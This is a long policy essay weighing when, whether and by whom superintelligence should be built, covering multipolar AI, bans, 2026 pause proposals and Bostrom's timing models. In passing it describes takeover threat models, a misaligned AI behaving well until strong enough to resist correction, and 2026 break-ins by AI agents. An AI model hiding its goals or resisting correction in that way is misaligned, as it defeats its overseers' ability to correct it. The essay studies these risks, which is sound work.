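In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written for the Foresight Institute, a technology research organisation, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann propose a way to get protection without a single ruler. They regard even a friendly AI in sole control as a benevolent dictator at best. They want many AI systems, deployed at about the same time for many owners with different aims, with none able to dominate.

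Peterson and colleagues think this could work because civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence. Companies and governments can do things that no individual can, and laws, markets and constitutions keep most of them cooperating most of the time. The founders of the United States divided power among institutions with opposed interests, mainly to avoid tyranny. Peterson and colleagues would apply the same principle to AI by trying to rule out the worst outcomes instead of choosing a perfect goal for one system.

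Companies and governments, however, are made of people, who need food, air and other people. AI systems might not need any of these, and could keep the peace among themselves even if no people survived. Peterson and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They expect civilisation to serve people as long as people have something to trade, but AGI would leave human skills with little or no value. As a remedy, they propose giving everyone alive on a chosen day an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space, an idea they take from the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler.

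Computers would have to become secure first, because an AI that could break into others' systems could ignore any rules. Researchers have known most of the necessary methods since the 1960s and 1970s, such as giving each program only the permissions it needs. A mathematical proof that a program is secure holds however intelligent the attacker is, as long as its assumptions about the hardware are true. The difficulty is adoption, because a security mechanism that costs even 3 per cent more is very unlikely to spread widely. Peterson and colleagues hope that secure systems can develop alongside the old ones and gradually replace them, as personal computers replaced mainframes. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 suggest that this replacement is far from complete.

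They propose an "active shield" against nanotechnology, a network of machines that watch for attacks, watch one another and act at once against any that malfunction. They admit that preventing biological attacks would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state. In their design, though, no person would see the data unless it met criteria that everyone had agreed in advance. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, started a somewhat similar system called ThinThread, which encrypted data about individuals until a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked those protections. Whoever can change the criteria could still abuse the system, so the safety of an active shield would depend on the process for changing its rules.

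The shield would also hold what Peterson and colleagues call an effective monopoly of force. It therefore partly resembles a singleton, except that no single person or government would own it. If it worked, it could stop both small groups and states, with less risk of tyranny.

Without such a shield, having many owners makes it more likely that one of them will do something terrible. If a hundred owners each had a 0.1 per cent chance per century of using a weapon that could end humanity, the combined risk would be 9.5 per cent a century, higher than Ord's figure for all dangers other than AI. A balance of power might restrain them. One participant in the online discussion *Fear of centralized power vs fear of misaligned AGI* imagines a world in which no AGI holds more than a fifth of the power, and weaker systems give way without a fight because they can predict who would win. Another replies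 that a world with a hundred such powers would be too unstable to last more than a few years.

Getting from today's world to the shield is also dangerous. Engineers could probably design one long before anyone could build it, which would give countries time to agree to switch it on together. But each country could also learn from the designs how to build weapons, and one country would probably be ready first. Even if no country wanted a war, each might attack for fear that another was about to. Peterson and colleagues write that they "see no simple answer to this challenge". A superintelligence could improve the designs and the plans for inspection, but rival governments would still have to trust each other enough to wait and switch the shield on together.

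## Does AI have to be built, and who decides when?

The argument for facing AI first starts from the premise that humanity will build superintelligence sooner or later. Some critics reject this premise, along with the comparison of building AI to drawing from an urn. They think humanity can choose not to build AI and can see what it is about to build.

### A choice or a draw?

Nuclear physicists in the 1930s couldn't know how hard a bomb would be to make until they had done much of the physics. AI companies, by contrast, have announced what they are trying to build, and the heads of several have signed a statement that it could cause human extinction. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) compares the money and people devoted to advancing AI with a dozen Manhattan Projects. Work on that scale continues only while investors and governments support it, and they could withdraw their support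 at any point before general AI is built.

The urn analogy is still partly right. Nobody knows which training run will produce the first system able to overpower its developers, so each larger run is a little like a blind draw from the urn. If many groups are doing these runs, a group that stops can still be killed by another group's system.

Unlike a grenade, an AGI could have aims. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 post on the LessWrong forum, contrasts ordinary inventions, which are mostly passive tools, with an AGI that would act on the values its creator had given it. Aguirre calls such a system a second species. Someone who draws a grenade soon learns whether it will explode, but a misaligned AI could behave well until it was strong enough to resist correction. Its developers might think it was safe and start relying on it for protection.

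Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in a November 2026 essay that people can change the size of the risks from AI, so they have to ask how to build it as well as whether to build it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes the essay at length and objects that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that careful work can make the risks very small. According to thezvi, Anthropic needs this to be true to justify its own race towards superintelligence.

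Unlike the players in the grenade game, who risk their own lives, AI developers risk everyone's. The LessWrong post argues that even a perfectly aligned AGI could look like an attack to people who did not share its creator's values. It imagines giving each of the world's eight billion people in turn the power to stop a deployment, and expects somebody to use it before the hundredth person's turn. Governments that felt threatened might bomb data centres whether or not anyone had solved alignment. If so, a race to build AI would increase the danger of war before any AI could protect people from it.

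One commenter replies that industrialisation also changed the world without everyone's consent. The commenter adds that if Google built an AGI that did only what Google wanted, somebody else could sell one that did what customers wanted. This reply is persuasive if AI improves gradually and many companies keep pace, but much weaker if the first company to succeed can stop the others.

### The case against building it

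Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to "outrace nanotechnology" in 2000, now wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explain why in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers do not write goals into a modern AI system. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and many different goals could produce the same scores. The system will therefore probably end up with goals nobody intended. A superintelligence with such goals would have uses for the Earth's matter and energy, and no reason to leave enough for people. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the failure as engineers normally do. They want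 a treaty that bans work towards superintelligence and puts the most powerful AI chips under international supervision.

They argue that even if other dangers would kill us anyway, that is no reason to build it, because a superintelligence of this kind would protect nobody. They see more hope in making people more intelligent, an approach Yudkowsky was unwilling to wait for in 2006. The arithmetic supports them if they are right about the risk. Even if building it carried only a 95 per cent risk, Ord's background hazard of about 0.09 per cent a year would take some 3,300 years to reach the same cumulative risk.

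Their conclusion depends on failure being nearly certain. The misbehaviour of AI agents in 2026 supports the claim that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted. But newer models also behaved better in some of the same tests, which suggests that developers have some control over the result. Tests on systems that people can still switch off don't show how much of that control developers would keep over a superintelligence.

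Aguirre's case doesn't depend on doom being nearly certain. He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and proposes that governments stop developers from combining all three at or above the human level. Developers could still build very capable "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three or remains under firm human control. He expects such tools to provide most of the benefits people hope to get from AGI, including advances in medicine and science.

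To enforce this, Aguirre wants governments to measure and cap the computing power developers use to train and run AI systems. Only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so regulators could have them build limits into the chips. Developers whose systems combined the three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, while developers of more limited systems would have legal protection. Aguirre accepts that humanity may one day choose to build something more powerful, once it has the science and the institutions to do so safely. His proposal therefore amounts to a long delay, with tools to help against other dangers in the meantime.

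Autonomy may be the hardest of the three properties to control. Anyone with a copy of a general model that only answers questions could turn it into an agent by connecting it to other software and giving it a task.

### Will somebody build it anyway?

Defenders of early AI can appeal to Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of a programmable mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage imagined in the 1820s and engineers had mostly built by 1991.

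The conjecture gives no dates, and Babbage's machine took about 170 years, so someone can accept the conjecture and still expect a determined humanity to delay superintelligence for a century. Sandberg also interprets it as a claim about what a civilisation could do if it wanted to, which is weaker than a claim about what it will do. But he adds that only one person or a small group needs to want it, and that technical feats generally get easier over time. A permanent refusal would therefore have to hold even as more and more people became able to break it.

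The argument for early AI doesn't require inevitability to be certain. In the earlier example of three dangers, *a* was AI's risk now, *b* its risk after humanity had faced the other two dangers, and *r* their combined risk of 7.85 per cent. Suppose that a successful AI removes both, and let *u* be the chance that somebody builds AI later even if humanity declines to build it now. Building AI now is better when

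1 − a > (1 − r)(1 − ub)

The table shows how large *u* has to be.

| AI's risk now | Waiting makes AI no safer | Waiting cuts AI's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | above 23% | above 26% |
| 50% | above 91% | never enough |
| 95% | above 99.6% | never enough |

If AI is only moderately dangerous, a one in four chance that somebody will build it anyway is enough to justify building it first. If it has an even chance of destroying humanity, someone who defends building it first must be more than 90 per cent sure that nobody can permanently prevent AI from being built, and must also believe that waiting would achieve almost nothing.

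Competition is the main reason to think that *u* is high even in the short term. Each company and government can reason that if it doesn't build AI, a rival will, and Aguirre adds that each believes it would be the best steward of the resulting power. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a version of this argument in November 2026, when he called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But if every competitor is building AI mainly because the others are, they might all stop under an agreement that each could verify.

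### What people have held back

Sandberg reviews many attempts to restrict technologies, some of which failed completely. In the 1990s the US government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad, but people could easily send computer code across borders. Governments have spent decades fighting recreational drugs, and producers have responded with new drugs and new ways of making them. When the federal government cut its funding for research on embryonic stem cells, private donors and individual states paid for it instead.

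Other restrictions have worked fairly well. A 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them in battle. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, though few people wanted it anyway. The treaty against chemical weapons has an effective enforcement body, and such weapons are much rarer than they could be. Secrecy orders on patents in the United States seem to have reduced later work on the inventions, even after officials lifted the orders.

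None of the bans Sandberg reviewed was completely effective, but he concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. Bans tend to fail when the technology can be developed cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when people have strong reasons to want it, or when many parties are involved.

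AI is a mixed case by these standards. Training the most powerful models takes huge data centres and chips that few companies can make, much as a nuclear bomb takes uranium or plutonium that few countries can produce. But companies and governments want advanced AI far more than anyone wanted blinding lasers. A finished model is a computer file that people can copy as easily as encryption software, so a ban would have to stop developers before they trained the model. That would become harder as better methods reduced the hardware they needed.

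Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent, and they provide evidence for both sides. International pressure and control of materials have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, but they did not prevent the first states from building bombs or accumulating thousands of them. Humanity could survive a few countries having nuclear weapons, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it could not survive even one misaligned superintelligence.

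A temporary ban is a more realistic aim than a permanent one. In the earlier timing example, with a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, even a ban that collapsed after 30 years would raise the chance of survival from 80 per cent to nearly 93 per cent.

Enforcing a ban could be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that countries might have to destroy an illegal data centre by force, and attacking one in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war. Suppose enforcement added an existential risk of 0.1 per cent a year, doubling the background hazard in the timing example. The best wait would fall from 46 years to 33, and the chance of survival from 93.6 to 90 per cent. Waiting would still be much better than building immediately, but a ban that caused several times as much danger would not be worth having.

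Sandberg observes that bans affect open researchers and companies more than criminals, because researchers want funding and respect, and companies fear lawsuits. A badly enforced ban on AI could therefore stop the most law-abiding laboratories while secret projects continued.

### Reducing the other risks first

If the reason to build AGI early is to reduce other dangers, humanity could first try to reduce them directly, without a superintelligence. Governments could add inspections to the treaty against biological weapons, which has no enforcement body, and restrict the most dangerous experiments with pathogens. They could also improve communication between nuclear powers.

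Technology can also help, and Sandberg describes three protective kinds. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less harmful, as carbon capture does for a coal-fired power station. Defensive technologies protect people from it, and substitutes make it unnecessary. He points out that people didn't have to develop long-range sea voyages before vaccines. If they had developed vaccines first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

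In the timing example, if the background hazard from other risks fell from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent a year, the best wait would grow from 46 years to 60, because each year of waiting would carry less risk. The chance of survival would rise from 93.6 to 96.1 per cent.

Under the most patient version of the proposal, a delay of ten thousand years is worthwhile if it cuts the eventual risk from AI by one percentage point. This makes sense only if the background hazard is below about 0.0001 per cent a year, which is roughly Ord's estimate for natural dangers other than disease, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. People would first have to eliminate nearly all the risk they create themselves. If the hazard stayed at Ord's estimate of its present level, humanity would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of lasting ten thousand years.

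Sandberg's review suggests a stronger objection. A laboratory that could make a dangerous pathogen is much smaller and easier to hide than a data centre, so governments may be able to hold back AI but not biology. Sandberg expects that if such "lightweight" deadly technologies are possible, somebody will eventually develop them, even if it is illegal. Humanity would then face a growing hazard without the AI that might have protected it. This is a good reason to want an aligned superintelligence before those technologies arrive, but a weaker reason to build one now, especially since AI assistance may help bring dangerous biology within reach of small groups.

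### Whose survival counts?

Even if everyone agreed on the best date for humanity, the people who control an AI might have reasons to use it sooner. In Binder's timing model, a government that cares only about its own survival accepts a larger risk than is best for humanity. If AI's risk falls by 10 per cent a year and the background hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, humanity should build AI once its risk reaches about 1 per cent, but a government that has a 1 per cent chance each year of perishing in a nuclear war will build it when the risk is still about 9 per cent.

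A leader who thought losing the race would be as bad as extinction, and expected a 10 per cent chance of losing it each year, would accept a 50 per cent risk. In each case the rest of humanity bears the risk too.

A new safety technique can then increase the total risk. Suppose AI's risk is 12 per cent today, so the government with the 9 per cent limit is still waiting. In two years, a treaty will transfer the decision to an international body that follows the best rule for humanity. That body would build AI about 25 years from now, and the total risk would be 3.4 per cent, including the background hazard during the wait. But if researchers publish a technique that immediately cuts AI's risk to 8 per cent, the government will build AI at once, and the total risk will be 8 per cent, more than twice as high.

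Without the treaty, the government would have waited about three years and then built AI at a risk of 9 per cent. The same technique would have helped by lowering that risk to 8 per cent. In this model, a safety technique does harm only if something would otherwise have stopped the reckless actor from building AI. So it is important to settle who decides before AI becomes safe enough to tempt the least cautious government or company while everyone else still considers it too dangerous.

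### Slowing down in 2026

In 2026, many of the people building AI asked governments to take over part of the decision about when to build it. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. They warned that once AI could automate AI research, progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of controlling the pace of AI development.

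The signatories wanted humanity to have the option of slowing down, though they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They thought humanity lacked that option because every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Defenders of early AI cite the same pressure as evidence that nobody can stop, but the signatories thought governments could help to solve the problem.

On 12 September Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes several obstacles to slowing down, including competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump. Any company could have slowed down by itself, but the industry's proposals depended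 on companies acting together and, to some extent, on regulation.

The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, promising to police themselves. According to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios report, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's essay. By then many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

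In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed that the law require risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators inside the companies, and that the government have the power to block training or releases. He also suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a new model to help build the next one. At Ord's background hazard, a 90-day pause would add about 0.02 of a percentage point to the risk from other dangers. If AI's risk is 20 per cent and research on near-final systems cuts it by a fifth each year, the same pause would reduce that risk by about one percentage point.

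On the same day, OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. This is a problem for the case for early AI, because such limits might leave AI too weak to protect humanity from other dangers, as Bernard feared.

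Critics attacked Amodei's plan from both sides. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called it "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford the fixed costs of such rules and small ones can't. thezvi thinks that Amodei's company, Anthropic, has standards that are far too low and that its race to superintelligence encourages others to race. Sacks is right that Anthropic could gain from rules that burden smaller competitors, but the power to block a training run would mainly affect the largest developers, including Anthropic.

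The US government has not agreed to slow down. News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trump told other leaders that he opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he admitted that it had "some bad elements" needing careful management. On the same day, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Fox News reported him as saying that he and Chinese president Xi Jinping both wanted regulations. He may have meant rules that the two countries set for themselves, since in the speech he objected to "globalist" ones.

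In September, the US and Chinese governments at least agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Such a channel could prevent an accident from starting a war, and shared tests are a first step towards rules that both sides could check.

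When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without a person involved. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to agree on which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

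Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China objected. Such controls may slow Chinese developers, but they do not slow American ones, and they give China a reason to build its own chip industry. Bessent said Chinese buyers were already ordering few of the chips they could still legally import because China was trying to make its own. If China succeeds, any later attempt to limit AI through the few companies that make advanced chips will need its consent.

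## Does the answer change if people alive now count most?

People who want AI early often argue that an aligned superintelligence would lower total existential risk by protecting humanity from other technologies. They often add that it would save people who will otherwise die of age and disease. About 170,000 people die every day, so a superintelligence that could cure aging and disease would do enormous good even if nothing else threatened humanity's survival.

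The two arguments can favour different dates. Suppose that waiting a hundred years would make AI almost perfectly safe, and that nothing else was likely to destroy humanity in the meantime. Waiting would benefit humanity as a whole, but almost everyone alive today would die before AI arrived.

### Astronomical waste

In 2003, Bostrom argued that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology. The same year, he published "Astronomical Waste", a paper on what is lost by delaying technology. It considers the impersonal view, which counts all possible future lives. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* calls the paper the intellectual foundation for the view that AI should be treated differently from housing, medicine or even war, because AI could end humanity.

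The argument is that a delay postpones a flourishing future, while an existential catastrophe destroys it. If that future would last a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of it, and one percentage point of extra existential risk loses a hundredth of it in expectation. Removing that percentage point would therefore justify a delay of up to ten million years. The people who die during the delay count too, but they are so few compared with everyone who might live later that they hardly affect the total.

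Bostrom now says that very long delays can "theoretically" be best on the impersonal view. In practice, humanity would have to survive the delay, and other dangers limit the wait long before the lost time matters. The impersonal view therefore supports the same wait as the models that maximise survival alone. In those models, the best wait was 46 years when AI's risk started at 20 per cent and fell by 5 per cent a year.

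The calculation treats an AI catastrophe as the loss of everything valuable in the future, and a strict utilitarian has reason to question that. An asteroid that sterilised the Earth would leave nobody alive, but a misaligned AI that killed everyone might go on to fill space with machines. If those machines were conscious and happy, an impartial observer would have to count their lives. Ignoring them relies on a preference for the human species, which many people share but which isn't utilitarian.

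A utilitarian who favours delay therefore has to explain why the machines' future would be worth less than ours. Perhaps the machines would feel nothing, or would suffer, or would care only about paperclips, but there is little evidence either way. Even if their future were worth 90 per cent as much as a human one, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point would still justify a delay of a million years. The objection succeeds only if the two futures are about equally good, and even then the takeover would be a disaster for the eight billion people it killed.

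### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom takes the person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the impersonal analysis for later work that he says may never get done.

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. The patient could wait for a better surgeon, but might die first. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which some critics use, because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe, while people who refuse superintelligence will still die, most of them within a few decades.

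His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He puts the average remaining life expectancy at 40 years, roughly the difference between a global life expectancy of 73 and a median age of a little over 30. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

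(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when *x* is below about 97 per cent. More generally, let *m₀* and *m₁* be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q₀* and *q₁* the quality of a year of life. Launching now is better than never launching when

x < 1 − (q₀m₁) / (q₁m₀)

The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent, or to 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

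### The wait that maximises life expectancy

Launching now and never launching are not the only choices, so Bostrom next lets the risk from AI fall over time. If it falls at a rate *g*, the highest risk that people alive now should accept is

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (g + m₀)

This closely resembles the rule for maximising humanity's survival, p = h / (g + h). The main difference is that each person's yearly chance of dying, 2.5 per cent in the model, replaces the background hazard *h*. That chance is about 28 times Ord's figure for *h*.

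In the earlier example, the limit is 32 per cent and the risk of an immediate launch is 20 per cent, so people alive now should want to launch at once. Their life expectancy would then be 1,120 years. Waiting 46 years would reduce it to about 460, because two-thirds of them would die before the launch. But the wait would raise humanity's chance of survival from 80 to nearly 94 per cent.

Almost all of the 2.5 per cent comes from ordinary deaths. Someone who accepts this argument could think that nanotechnology and engineered pathogens pose no existential risk and still want superintelligence at about the same date. The argument therefore doesn't support the claim that early AI lowers total existential risk.

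The constant death rate also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A rate of 2.5 per cent a year would mean about 200 million deaths, but the actual number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or less than 0.8 per cent of the population. (The rate among people alive now will rise as they age.) With a starting risk of 20 per cent, waiting is worthwhile in the model only if safety work cuts that risk by more than about 9 per cent a year. With the actual death rate, a cut of about 3 per cent a year would justify at least a short wait. In the example, where the risk falls by 5 per cent a year, people alive now would therefore gain from some delay after all.

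### Impatience and caution

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom models this with a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 undiscounted years, and a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to about 44 per cent.

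The table gives some of his best waits. In each cell, the first figure is without discounting and the second is with a 3 per cent discount rate.

| Yearly fall in AI's risk | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none / none | none / never launch | none / never launch |
| 1% | none / none | none / 29 years | 14 years / 76 years |
| 10% | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 years / 11.3 years | 13.8 years / 15.8 years |
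| 50% | 2.6 years / 2.6 years | 3.9 years / 3.9 years | 4.6 years / 4.6 years |

Discounting makes the biggest difference when safety improves slowly. A commenter complained that the 1,400-year lifespan was arbitrary, and that with a lifespan of a million years, launching immediately would have been best in the model in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that he had chosen the number only as an illustration, but replied that his fuller models would not give that result even for lives of a billion years. At a 3 per cent discount rate, a life of a billion years is worth only slightly more than one of 1,400.

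If superintelligence also made life better, people would have more reason to hurry. With a 3 per cent discount rate and a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, doubling the quality of life shortens the best wait from 11.3 to 6.7 years. This effect has a limit, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy the better life. At that rate of progress, it is worth waiting whenever the risk is above about 34 per cent, however good life would be afterwards. If the improvement is large enough, discounting can also start to favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

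Most people would also refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them at once. Bostrom allows for this by making each extra year worth less than the one before. In the same case, with doubled quality of life, the model's best wait then rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is about 21 per cent. If safety improves by only 1 per cent a year, the best wait is 4.4 years, and the risk at launch is 48 per cent.

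### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice in 2024. As Bostrom summarises it, a planner in Jones's model decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

A simple version shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and the planner can stop at any time and keep the gains. Suppose also that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today. Another year of AI is worthwhile until that ratio reaches ten, because the growth rate is ten times the risk.

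If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (γ = 1 in the notation of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model), the planner runs the AI for 40 years. People become 55 times as rich if they survive, but the cumulative risk of extinction is 33 per cent. If extra consumption loses its value faster (γ = 2), growth alone is a weaker reason for rich people to risk their lives. The planner then stops after about four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the cumulative risk is about 4 per cent.

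The conclusion changes if AI also reduces mortality. Bostrom reports that Jones's planner then accepts a much greater cumulative risk. Once people are rich, extra income matters little to them, but extra years of life still matter a great deal. Economists and philosophers who argue for speed therefore both rely mainly on the medical advances AI might bring.

### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the years before anyone can build AGI from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it fully. He expects safety to improve fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can work with the real system. In one scenario, the risk falls by 5 per cent a year for ten years before AGI exists. It then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, and more slowly after that.

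If the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent in this scenario, the best pause is 3.6 months. But if people could also choose when AGI arrives, they would do best to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it, an approach Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch at a risk of about 10 per cent instead of 8, but nine years sooner.

Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would choose the slower path, which gives humanity a 90.8 per cent chance of survival at Ord's background hazard, compared with 89.4 per cent for the faster one. The gap is small, and a longer pause would improve both figures, so the two ethical views disagree more about whether to hurry towards general AI than about whether to pause near the end of its development.

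Bostrom also considers a developer who doesn't know how dangerous the system is but can test it during the pause. The developer's best plan is to launch sooner if the tests go well and later if they go badly. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. A developer who will launch whatever the tests show gets neither benefit.

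A pause could also go wrong. If it came too early and achieved nothing, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects, and a temporary ban could become permanent. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on safety work, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leader is currently only a few months ahead, so the pause would be short.

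### Old and young

People alive now would not all benefit most from the same launch date. Suppose that AI's risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. Under the timing formula without discounting, someone with ten years left to live would do best with a launch in about four months, at a risk of 48 per cent. Someone with sixty years left would do best to wait nearly 13 years, until the risk was 13 per cent. People who are poor or unhappy also have more reason to gamble on an early launch than people who already live well.

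Bostrom adds that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off will probably favour an earlier launch, since the old and the sick have the most to gain and can't wait. He rejects the opposite view, that people who have reached about seventy have already had a full life and gain little from more, which would favour the young and a later launch. One of his reasons is that old people themselves value more time. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

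Concern for relatives complicates both positions. An old woman might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. But he counts only concern for people who already exist, and many people also care about descendants not yet born.

### Replies to Bostrom

Commenters on Bostrom's paper made that last point repeatedly. Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy life-years leaves out, such as a world that doesn't end. habryka thought that ignoring future people was sociopathic, and that earlier generations would have risked everything for tiny chances of immortality if they had reasoned this way.

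Bostrom answered that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct on its own. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible ethical view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. habryka replied that governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead, and Bostrom responded that they spend far more on the present population. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked the plainest version of the question.

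Even a little concern for future generations makes the best launch date much later. One commenter rebuilt Bostrom's model and asked what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy would still be about 1,008 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 to 6 per cent. The recommendation to hurry therefore holds only if people give future generations almost no weight.

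The same commenter noticed that the simplest model gives equal value to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with very long lives for the rest. Most people would find the second option monstrous, even though it would leave survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing part of the population by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. His reply means that the 97 per cent figure should not guide policy, but in the later models launching is still sometimes the best choice at a risk near 50 per cent.

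Others objected to the range of outcomes considered. A superintelligence aligned with a few powerful people might keep everyone else in lasting servitude, which could be worse than death. It might also provide life-extending treatments only to the rich. If only 3,000 billionaires lived 1,400 years, the average life expectancy of eight billion people would rise by about four and a half hours. Either possibility lowers the risk that an ordinary person should accept.

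In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom worries most about how people will use Bostrom's paper. He accepts that an aligned superintelligence could greatly extend life, but doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom never mentions consent. He also fears that AI companies will treat the calculations as a reason to race. In the online discussion, Bostrom agreed that people would probably quote the paper carelessly, but said that an analysis of the trade-offs could inform the decision no matter who should make it. Bostrom also warns in the paper that its models do not support any particular policy.

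### Longer lives without superintelligence

Bostrom's argument for speed is strongest if superintelligence is the only hope of a much longer life. Some commenters thought he should have estimated the chance that ordinary medicine would greatly extend lives before superintelligence could. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He regards that possibility as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible. He also agreed that better treatments for ageing, or better ways of preserving people's brains until doctors could revive them, would justify waiting longer.

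People could reasonably change their minds before such treatments arrived. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to launch in 50 years if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Most people alive now could then expect to live to see the launch, and their risk of dying during the delay would be lower than over ten years at today's death rates.

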